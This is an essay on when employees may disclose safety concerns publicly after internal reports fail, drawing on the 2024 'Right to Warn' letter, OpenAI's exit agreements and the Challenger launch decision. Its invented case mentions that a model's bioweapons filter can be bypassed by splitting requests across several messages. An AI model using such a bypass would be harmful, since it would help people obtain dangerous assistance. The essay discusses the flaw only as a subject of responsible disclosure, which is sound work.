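# When an internal safety report has failed, and when employees may then go public

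## What it can mean for an internal report to fail

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by current or former workers of the organisation responsible. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) explains that researchers usually also require the disclosure to go to someone who may be able to act on it. Many of the rules that protect whistleblowers allow an employee to take confidential information to the press only after other channels have failed. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter by current and former employees of leading AI companies, includes a similar condition. A rule's failure condition defines when earlier channels count as having failed. It is often vague, and "failed" has at least five plausible meanings, which can give opposite answers about whether the same employee may go public.

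In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company is testing a new model's filter, which should block requests for help in making biological weapons. She finds that the filter lets such requests through when a user splits them across several messages. She writes up her tests and sends them to her manager. The company plans to release the model in six weeks. Her results are confidential and would show any reader how to get past the filter. She also doesn't know everything that goes on in the company, and another team may already have built a second filter that catches what the first one misses.

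### The company, an authority and the public

The engineer could take her concern to three audiences. An internal report would go to her manager, a compliance office, an anonymous hotline or the board. An external report would go to an authority, such as a regulator, the police or a legislator. A public disclosure would make the information available to everyone, usually through the press or online. Wim Vandekerckhove, a researcher on whistleblowing, treats the three as tiers, according to a summary of his work for the REF, the national assessment of British university research.

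Rules usually rank the audiences in that order, but the reasons for doing so are stronger at some steps than at others. The plainest reason is that the engineer has promised to keep the company's information confidential. Also, the fewer outsiders who learn it, the less harm she does if she turns out to be wrong. Another reason is to protect trade secrets, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have said could be exposed by laws with whistleblower protections when lobbying against them, as The Information reported. This is a much stronger reason to keep test results from newspapers than from a regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that companies can give sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

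Dangerous technical detail works similarly. Bommasani and colleagues say that people can discuss a model's general risks in public without undermining security, but that details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it. The engineer could therefore tell a journalist that the filter fails without explaining how, though people might not believe her without the explanation.

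The last reason to start inside, and probably the best, is that it gives the company a chance to put things right. Only the company can repair the filter before release, and a colleague who knows about the second filter could correct the engineer's mistake in five minutes. This reason weakens every week, because the chance is worth little once the company has released the model.

Not every rule requires employees to report internally before going to a regulator. A. J. Brown, a scholar of whistleblowing law, described to Canadian parliamentarians a regime that would protect a report to a regulator "whether they've gone internally or not" (openparliament.ca). American securities law goes further in one respect, because the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover employees who report only inside the company.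 A rule that employees must use other channels before going public, known as an exhaustion requirement, can therefore still let the engineer skip her employer and go straight to an authority.

Most people report internally first and continue to report internally. Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied 868 callers to a British advice line for whistleblowers and found that 80.7% of their 1,516 attempts to raise concerns were internal. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) sampled 30 well-known cases and found that half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it. Selection probably explains much of the difference, since a concern that stays inside an organisation rarely becomes a well-known case. Both studies found that people tend to turn to a more independent recipient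 each time they try again.

### Five meanings of "failed"

The narrowest meaning is that no channel exists. This is rarely literally true, since almost every employee has a manager. But the engineer may have no channel to anyone with the power to delay the release, or may not know of one. A campaign group that interviewed AI company insiders for *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* found that many did not know or understand their employer's reporting system, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about it. California has required certain AI companies to set up anonymous channels since the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, so what their staff now lack may be a channel outside the company. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing whistleblower protections tend to cover violations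 of law. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law, and an engineer with that complaint might find no authority responsible for hearing it.

A channel can also be unsafe, meaning that using it would probably lead to retaliation, destruction of evidence, or control of the case by the person complained about. Suppose the engineer can report only to the research lead who set the release date. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes nearly the same case, in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The paper proposes an ethics board that could receive the report and pass it to the directors. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted a subtler conflict of interest at OpenAI, whose whistleblower channels ran through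 its legal team, which would also have to answer on the company's behalf.

Anonymity does not always solve this problem. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that most people who used a specialist channel, such as a hotline or internal audit, had already raised the matter with someone else, usually a manager. The manager could then guess who had prompted the investigation. The invented engineer is in this position because she sent her results to her manager before she thought of herself as a whistleblower.

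An unsafe channel can fail before anyone uses it, which isn't true of the other kinds of failure. The engineer has to predict how the company would treat her, and the available figures give her some reason to worry but little information about her own employer. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases. One AI insider the campaign group interviewed expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than firing. Such consequences would be harder to predict and prove.

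Most people would first take failure to mean silence. Three weeks after her report, the engineer has received only an automatic acknowledgement. Whether the channel has failed depends on how long the company may take to reply, and some statutes, including European Union and Australian ones, set deadlines. Where no rule sets one, the release date is a sensible substitute, because a reply that arrives after the release cannot affect it. Silence seems to be common among people who seek help. Of 931 National Health Service whistleblowers who had contacted the advice charity Protect since 2017, 31% said their employer had ignored their concerns, according to Prospect's *The true cost of ignoring whistleblowers*. That figure cannot be taken as the rate for employers in general, because people whose employer dealt with the problem have little reason to call an advice line.

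An investigation makes it harder to tell whether a report has failed. If the company tells the engineer in week two that it is looking into her results, and she hears no more before the release, she has had a reply but no substantive answer. She may also doubt that the investigation is serious. Among the advice-line callers who went to a specialist channel and got an investigation, at least half did not trust the investigation.

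A company may also respond to a concern by dismissing it. The usual data do little to distinguish dismissal from silence. "Nothing is done" was the most common result in Vandekerckhove and Phillips's sample, but they applied that label both to callers whose employer had ignored them and to callers whose employer had denied the wrongdoing. The two should be separated when considering when someone may go public. Skivenes and Trygstad, who studied the Norwegian public sector, offer a test that separates them. They count a report as needing repetition if it has brought "no improvement in, explanation for, or clarification of" the misconduct from those who can do something about it. If the head of safety writes back that a second filter catches split requests, and attaches the results, the engineer has an explanation and the channel has worked, even though the company rejected her concern. If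 the reply is only "closed, not a priority", she has received no improvement, explanation or clarification.

In the broadest sense, an internal report fails if the danger remains, whatever answer the company gave. Suppose the company accepts the engineer's findings, thanks her, and schedules a repair for two months after the release. Nobody ignored her or told her she was wrong, but the filter still does not work on release day. Near and Miceli count whistleblowing as effective if the practice ended within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the report, so a courteous reply alone is not enough. But some danger nearly always remains, since no filter catches every request it should. This definition of failure therefore needs a threshold for how much remaining danger is too much, and the engineer and her company may disagree about that threshold.

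### Failure of procedure and failure of outcome

These five meanings involve either a failure of procedure, in which nobody competent considered the report, or a failure of outcome, in which competent people considered it and decided wrongly. A missing channel, an unsafe channel and silence are usually failures of procedure. A danger that survives a proper review is a failure of outcome. Dismissal can be either, since the manager may have closed the report unread, or the safety team may have rerun the tests and accepted a risk it should have rejected.

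These two failures need different proof. To show that nobody considered her report, the engineer needs dates, messages and perhaps the name of the person who closed it, all of which a judge could check without knowing anything about machine learning. To show that the company decided wrongly, she has to prove that the filter is inadequate, which is the technical question in dispute. The dispute may not be purely technical, because both sides could agree on every test result and disagree only about how much risk is acceptable. Her case is stronger if the company's safety policy required the filter to pass a certain test before release, because she can then judge the decision by the company's own standard.

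Either version can also be abused. A company could keep its employees from ever going public under a purely procedural condition by answering every report promptly and changing nothing. If the condition depended only on outcomes, any employee who lost an internal argument could claim that the channel had failed, and some of them would be mistaken.

One failed attempt is also weak evidence that the whole company has failed. Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied an advice line run by the charity Public Concern at Work, now called Protect. In *Whistleblowing*, by the charity and the University of Greenwich, the share of callers whose concern led to any investigation rose from 20% at the first attempt to 52% at the third. Persistence might be the cause, or the people who persisted might have had stronger cases. Among callers who reported some reaction from management, the share who had been fired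 also rose, from 24% after one attempt to 32% after three. Repeated attempts also take time, so an engineer with six weeks may have room for two if the first reply comes quickly.

### What the failure condition decides, and who applies it

A failure condition affects whether an employee is protected after she sends a file to a journalist, not whether she can send it. A condition in a company's policy determines whether the company's promise not to retaliate covers the disclosure. A condition in a statute determines whether the law protects her against firing, or gives her a defence if the company sues. Without such protection, she faces the usual consequences of breaking a confidentiality agreement. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes Christopher Wylie, who told the press how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook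 profiles, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for violating nondisclosure agreements.

The engineer has to judge whether her internal report has failed before she speaks publicly, using only the information she has at the time. The company, a court or a tribunal judges this later, with access to the documents and often with knowledge of how the release went. Her protection can therefore depend on whether the rule requires that the report actually failed or only that she reasonably believed it had. Suppose another team was already repairing the filter and nobody told her. She would lose her protection under the first test, because the channel was working, but keep it under the second.

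Brown's proposal to the Canadian parliamentarians contains both points of view. It would protect disclosure to the media where there are "reasonable grounds for concluding", after a reasonable time, that nobody has dealt adequately with the earlier reports, or where a court "can be reasonably satisfied" that no safe mechanism existed. He adds that a person with reasonable concerns about the lack of a safe mechanism should have a public-interest defence. A company policy raises a further difficulty, because the company will be the first to rule on whether its own channels failed.

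### Confidential information and opinion

All of this applies only to confidential information. If the engineer says publicly that AI companies release models too quickly, or that she has lost faith in her employer's judgement, she reveals no confidential information, so she does not need to show that any channel failed.

The exception is a contract that forbids criticism itself. According to The Information, until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a policy it has since removed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, said at the time that he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company openly, according to Quartz. Such an agreement makes employees give up money to voice an opinion. A rule that lets them go public once an internal report has failed doesn't help, because their complaint is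 not about an unanswered report.

Stating an opinion can also disclose a fact. Suppose an engineer who tested the safeguards on her company's next model writes, five weeks before the release, "I would not trust the safeguards on the next model." The sentence is phrased as an opinion, but an attentive reader would infer that a test went badly, and her company could plausibly argue that she had disclosed the result.

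## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

The letter grew out of the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. They also could not reveal that the agreement existed, which helped keep its terms secret for years.

Daniel Kokotajlo knew the terms and had not agreed to them. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI insiders with concerns, recounts his case. Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign. The equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million.

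Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published a document from April 2023 showing that Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled the equity, according to Business Insider. OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement terms, but the release was incomplete in at least one case. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017. The company had released Schlatter from his promise not to criticise it, but not from his promise to keep that agreement secret, so he emailed to ask permission to say that he had been released.

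Refusing to sign let Kokotajlo keep his right to state opinions, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. He said at the time that he was "still not completely free to speak". The letter is meant to address both restrictions, though confidentiality is much harder to address.

Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. He said he had nothing to warn about and wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell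 endorsed the letter.

### The four principles

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not oversee those companies effectively. The signatories think ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much because many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. They ask companies to accept four principles.

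William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI that February, published a commentary on it. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* matches each of the letter's principles to a type of information.

| Principle | What the company would promise | Information covered, according to Saunders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no interference with vested equity because of it | Public information, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential |
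| 2 | A verifiably anonymous process for reporting to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to a concern |
| 3 | A culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients | Confidential information, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
| 4 | No retaliation for publicly sharing confidential information after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern |

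The third and fourth principles overlap, and the letter contains no rule for choosing between them. Saunders defines trade secrets and intellectual property narrowly, as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to replicate it. The invented engineer's test results on the biological-weapons filter would not help anyone copy the model. On Saunders's reading, she could therefore take them to a newspaper on the first day under the third principle, but under the fourth she would have to use the anonymous process first.

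Perhaps the signatories meant the third principle to cover concerns stated in general terms and the fourth to cover the evidence behind them. Saunders's illustration of the third fits this reading. He imagines a company whose staff openly discuss not caring whether its systems make fair decisions, and argues that an employee should be able to say so outside the company. But this reading is a guess, and it leaves a gap. The detail the engineer has most reason to keep quiet is the trick that defeats her filter, and the exception for trade secrets does not cover it because it is not a trade secret in Saunders's sense. Only the fourth principle's general request to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily would discourage her from disclosing it.

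### What makes a process "adequate"

The fourth principle works differently depending on what the company has built. Where no adequate anonymous process exists, employees "retain their freedom" to report their concerns to the public, and nothing has to fail first. Where one does exist, they should use it "initially" and may go public only after it has failed. ("Retain" is an odd word, since the signatories complain in the same letter that confidentiality agreements have already taken this freedom away.)

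An adequate process must be anonymous and must reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories join the three recipients with "and", so a hotline to the compliance department would not qualify, and neither would a secure line to the whole board alone. The second principle adds that the anonymity must be verifiable, presumably so that employees need not rely on the company's assurance. Saunders gives the example of an inadequate phone line to a single director who can tell who is calling and can suppress anything embarrassing. Because an unsafe channel like this was never adequate, an employee would not have to try it and wait for it to fail.

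This is a demanding standard. When the letter appeared, OpenAI pointed to its Integrity Line, a hotline for anonymous concerns that it had opened that spring. The company's description of the line, which Senator Warren's office (2024) later quoted in a letter to Altman, does not mention regulators or an outside expert body. Her office also asked how many reports had gone to the board, which suggests that they did not go there automatically. Taken literally, the fourth principle would have left OpenAI's employees free to go public in June 2024 without using the hotline.

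A company also cannot create a regulator where none exists. Saunders lets an independent organisation stand in when there is no regulator or the regulators lack the expertise. The letter does not provide for this, so a company could do everything it can and still not have an adequate process.

### Eve and the thirty days

The letter does not define "failed" or specify who decides whether a process has failed. It also leaves unclear whether an employee keeps her protection if she reasonably but wrongly believes that it has. Having three recipients adds another problem, because the board might reject a concern that the regulator is still considering.

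The letter does not settle cases like Kokotajlo's own. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed. The letter does not make clear whether an internal report has failed when a leader says he agrees with the concern but it remains unresolved.

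Saunders comes closest to an answer. In his example of the fourth principle working well, the policies of an imaginary company, AICorp, give it 30 days to indicate how it will address a concern. Eve, an employee, reports through the anonymous process and hears nothing for 30 days. She then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as possible. In the bad example, Eve decides not to try the same process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

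If the company has set itself a deadline, the good example treats silence past it as a failed report. It is also a little stricter on the company than it first appears. An automatic acknowledgement or a note that someone is looking into the matter would not indicate how AICorp will address the concern, so neither should count as a response. The weakness is that AICorp chooses the length of the wait. An engineer with six weeks until a release would have 12 days left after a 30-day wait, and none after a 60-day one. Neither Saunders nor the letter provides an exception for imminent danger that would let the engineer go public without waiting.

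The bad example settles less, because Eve both skips the process and reveals intellectual property. Saunders doesn't discuss an employee who skips the process but tells a reporter very little. The word "initially" in the letter probably rules that out too, unless the third principle permits it.

Neither example covers a reasoned dismissal, and a 30-day wait cannot settle whether one is an adequate response. Suppose that on day 29 AICorp writes to Eve that its safety team reran her tests, confirmed the flaw and judged the risk acceptable, and that the company will release the model on schedule. AICorp could fairly call this a response. Eve could reply that it doesn't indicate how the concern will be addressed, since the company has decided not to address it.

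Elsewhere in his commentary, Saunders writes that employees should never need to go public if the other processes are "fair and responsive". AICorp's reply looks both, so by that standard the channel worked and Eve should stay quiet. But he also asks companies not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern publicly "claiming the process has failed", which suggests that Eve's claim alone would be enough. Saunders calls the four points principles rather than laws and expects whoever implements them to work out the details. He also hopes that employees and the public could tell whether a company was broadly respecting them, but in Eve's case they could not.

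### Reporting to three recipients at once

Saunders gives his more useful idea for dealing with a reasoned dismissal when he discusses the second principle. He wants a concern to go to the company's board, a regulator and an independent organisation at the same time. In his example, the recipients are every director of AICorp, an employee of a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the concern falls within its remit, and a technically trained employee of a government body with expertise but no regulatory power.

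This means an employee no longer has to try the company, wait, and then start again with an authority. An engineer with six weeks would have time for one wait but not three in a row. A manager would also find it harder to suppress the report once two outsiders had copies. The company loses the chance to correct a simple misunderstanding before outsiders hear about it, but this harms it much less than a newspaper story would, because Saunders would require the independent organisation to keep what it receives confidential.

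The main benefit is that someone without a stake in the release could check the company's answer. If AICorp replied that a second filter catches what the first one misses, the outside body could ask for the test results and see whether they covered the engineer's method. She may never see those results herself, but if they were good, she could drop the matter with more confidence than a letter from her employer would give her. If AICorp refused to hand them over, that would be evidence that its answer was weak. Saunders does not say that the company would have to cooperate, and without its evidence the outside body could do little more than compare the engineer's account with the company's.

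He also suggests a form of public warning that reveals almost nothing. A sufficiently credible organisation could announce that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was not behaving responsibly on a particular issue. Readers would learn that independent experts were worried without learning how to get past the filter.

Saunders does not give the independent organisation's judgement any effect on Eve's right to go public. The obvious rule would be that a reasoned dismissal counts as failure if the organisation finds the reasons unsound and the company goes ahead anyway. This would have the advantage of taking the decision away from both Eve and AICorp, but the organisation would then need its own deadline. Otherwise Eve could get an answer from the company and never get one from the organisation.

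### Replies and objections

In OpenAI's public reply, spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She also mentioned the hotline and a new safety committee. The reply did not address the fourth principle. Google declined to comment.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, responded much more fully in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. He supported whistleblower protections in some form, but thought this letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous. His objection is unfair where an adequate internal process exists, since the letter's principle would require employees to use it first. It is much closer to the truth where none exists, because employees then only have to avoid releasing information unnecessarily, and they decide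 what is necessary. The standard for adequacy is so high that most employees would probably have started out without an adequate process.

The signatories argue in their defence that a company can end this situation whenever it likes by building the process. Mowshowitz, citing Saunders and Ziegler, thinks this is the letter's purpose. Companies are unlikely to set up a channel that reaches outsiders unless they lose something by not having one. This is a good argument for the principle's structure, but it doesn't make early disclosure of dangerous detail any safer.

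Achiam also argued that a request to discuss risks without confidential material would have been "perfectly sufficient". The letter's reception is some evidence against him, because a company can dismiss a warning that lacks evidence even when the warning is right. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published the same day, complained that the allegations were thin but granted that confidentiality agreements might explain why. The one specific complaint it found from Kokotajlo was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. By August, Senator Warren's office wrote that Microsoft had reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny.

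His last objection was that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff reserved the right to block a launch or attack it publicly afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues regularly brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that staff can object inside the company without losing their colleagues' trust, but it is weaker evidence about whether colleagues would be as open with someone who might take their documents to a reporter.

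Jacob Hilton, another signatory, defended the principle by pointing to the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies ask the public to rely on. He argued that an employee who sees her company break one can tell only the company, and that outsiders have no good way to find out. He asked for protection only for people who disclose "responsibly", a request that is narrower than the one Achiam attacked but no more precise.

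Mowshowitz thought the fourth principle went too far. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage inside companies. He preferred the first three principles and an honour system, under which people break confidentiality only when things are bad enough and then accept the consequences, though he wanted to spare them lawsuits and blacklisting.

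The honour system is appealing because the sacrifice it requires discourages careless disclosures, but it discourages careful ones too, especially by people with little money or an insecure visa. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth just to keep the right to criticise. A rule that depends on such people will miss many warnings, and a willingness to make sacrifices is not good evidence that someone has read the test results correctly.

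### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with employees, and a letter of 1 July 2024 urged the SEC's chair to enforce the rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that employees had to give up the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers, and needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

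The allegation about consent matters most for a failure condition. If an employee must try a regulator before going to the press, but needs her employer's permission to contact one, her employer can stop her from meeting the condition.

US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested such permission since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it. The company told other senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, and that its handbook allowed reports to any government agency. AIWI found no public record of SEC action on the complaint.

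### What companies have accepted since

Companies have moved furthest on the first principle. Besides OpenAI's changes, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that his company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since the start of June and would not enforce the old ones. On the second principle, companies have mostly set up hotlines and written policies. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation against employees who use its channels and confirms their right to report to government agencies.

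Companies have done less about the fourth principle. AIWI's account of company changes, which runs to early 2026, includes no promise to protect someone who gives confidential information to the public after other channels have failed. Anthropic may have come closest. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, gave it full marks for stating that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. That statement helps Eve only if "whistleblowing" includes talking to a reporter, and the mark alone does not show whether it does.

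A company that accepted the principle could still abandon it later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Those commitments were public and concerned the companies' central business. A promise to tolerate a damaging leak would be at least as tempting to withdraw, and an employee would have to rely on it when the company most regretted making it.

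## The Challenger launch and the duty to try internal channels first

The "Right to Warn" letter assumes that employees should try an adequate internal process before going public. Philosophers who argue about that duty often test it on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up just after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It is a hard case because when engineers objected to the launch, their managers heard them out, argued with them and overruled them, about twelve and a half hours before lift-off.

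The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, questioned both engineers and managers in the months after the accident. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, gave his view in *Ethical Decisions*, a paper he first presented in a talk at MIT in January 1987. He thought the failure began long before the eve of the launch, because Thiokol's managers let nothing interfere with making and shipping boosters.

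### The warnings before launch night

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The second ring was supposed to hold if the first leaked. A test in 1977 showed that pressure opened the joint slightly, although the designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed Thiokol's contract, objected in memos of January 1978 and January 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and this is the earliest recorded failure of the internal channel.

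Boisjoly's worry about cold weather came from a launch on 24 January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature yet. He inspected the recovered boosters and found that hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, longer than the 0.6-second critical phase of ignition. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

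On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and asked for a team to solve the problem. An earlier attempt to form one had almost entirely failed. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly quotes his notebook entry, which says that the memo "finally got some response" and that the team first met on 15 August. Four days later, Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that work on the seals should speed up but that it was safe to keep flying.

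Thiokol had therefore accepted Boisjoly's concern and given him what he asked for, but the danger remained. By October the team could not get the help it needed from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with the word "HELP!", and Boisjoly complained in writing three days later. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Thiokol proposed closing this one, citing the team's work as one reason. Allan McDonald, who would argue against the launch seven weeks later, sent the proposal but noted that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time.

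Marshall's tracking system listed the seal problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, later called that entry an error. Whether or not it was, a report that only partly succeeds can do some harm. In this case, the team that existed because the seals were dangerous had become a reason to stop tracking the problem.

### The night of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. At about 8.45 p.m. Eastern time they joined a teleconference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. They presented their charts, and Lund recommended not launching until the O-rings reached 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programmes, supported him. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the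 contractor's advice, so at that point the engineers' recommendation stood.

Mulloy disagreed with their reading of the data. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. Kilminster asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four executives made the decision without the engineers.

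At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Hardy testified that Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle projects manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed. Nobody spoke up. McDonald, who was at Kennedy, kept arguing with Reinartz and Mulloy after the call. Reinartz and Mulloy then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager above them, about bad weather where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Challenger lifted off at 11.38 the next morning with its O-rings at about 31°F.

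Thiokol's reversal was mainly a failure of outcome, because competent people considered the evidence and decided wrongly. The failure at Marshall was one of procedure, because the people who made the final launch decision never considered Thiokol's objections. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of the objections.

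The caucus also had a procedural fault that a record of the meeting might not reveal. NASA normally made contractors prove that it was safe to fly. Lund testified that that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he failed to notice the change. The engineers could not prove that the joint would fail, so the managers approved the launch, though nobody had proved that the joint would hold. Hardy said that anyone who wanted to speak had been free to, and he may well have been right, but an open discussion does little good if the wrong side has to prove its case.

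### What the engineers could show

When the engineers warned managers against the launch, they had evidence of danger but did not know that the O-rings would fail. They could show that the coldest flight so far had the worst leak of hot gas, that cold rubber sprang back slowly, and that the O-rings would be roughly 25°F colder than on any earlier flight.

The engineers couldn't say how likely a failure was. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that NASA asked him several times to quantify his concern and that he had no more data to give. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but two flights were weak evidence of a trend. Four test motors had fired at 47 to 52°F without a leak, though workers had repaired the putty in their joints beforehand. Managers also cited a test at 30°F that produced no leak.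 According to Boisjoly, that test revealed little about the real joint because the test ring was a solid block of metal that could not flex. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

The flight records contained better evidence. The managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, and those showed no pattern by temperature. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had made that comparison before the launch.

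The engineers' behaviour the next morning also suggests that they feared a disaster but did not expect one. Boisjoly told colleagues he hoped that the launch would be safe but that the seals would come back burned almost through, so that someone with authority would stop the flights. Experts had told the engineers that a leaking booster would explode at ignition, so as the shuttle cleared the tower, Ebeling whispered that they had just dodged a bullet.

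McDonald's argument fit what they knew somewhat better. He told Mulloy that the booster had never been qualified for such cold, and that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant, not the seals. The two men still disagreed, but documents and test records could help settle the question, and McDonald did not have to predict an explosion.

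### De George's conditions

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, gave the best-known defence of an exhaustion requirement in his textbook *Business Ethics*. He justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents. An employee may go public, in his view, when three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
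3. If the superior does nothing effective, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, going as far as the board if that is necessary and possible.

She has a duty to go public only when two more hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

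The harm the engineers feared on the night before the launch was serious enough to meet De George's standard, though they could show only a risk of it. De George can hardly mean that harm must be certain, because then nobody could give a warning in time. The engineers had also reported the risk to their superiors, in writing in July and in person that night.

The engineers had not exhausted every channel. Their objection had reached a senior vice president but not Morton Thiokol's chief executive or board, who would have had to learn about O-rings for the first time at midnight. None of the engineers telephoned Aldrich either, although NASA had asked everyone involved to contact him or Moore with objections about the weather. Aldrich worked for NASA, Thiokol's customer, so calling him would have been an external report, which De George's condition does not require. It was also the step most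 likely to work. The engineers may have assumed that he already knew of their concerns. The Online Ethics Center says McDonald learned only at the launch that Reinartz had not passed them on.

Their evidence would probably have convinced an impartial observer that nobody had good grounds for calling the launch safe, although it was too weak to show that the joint would fail.

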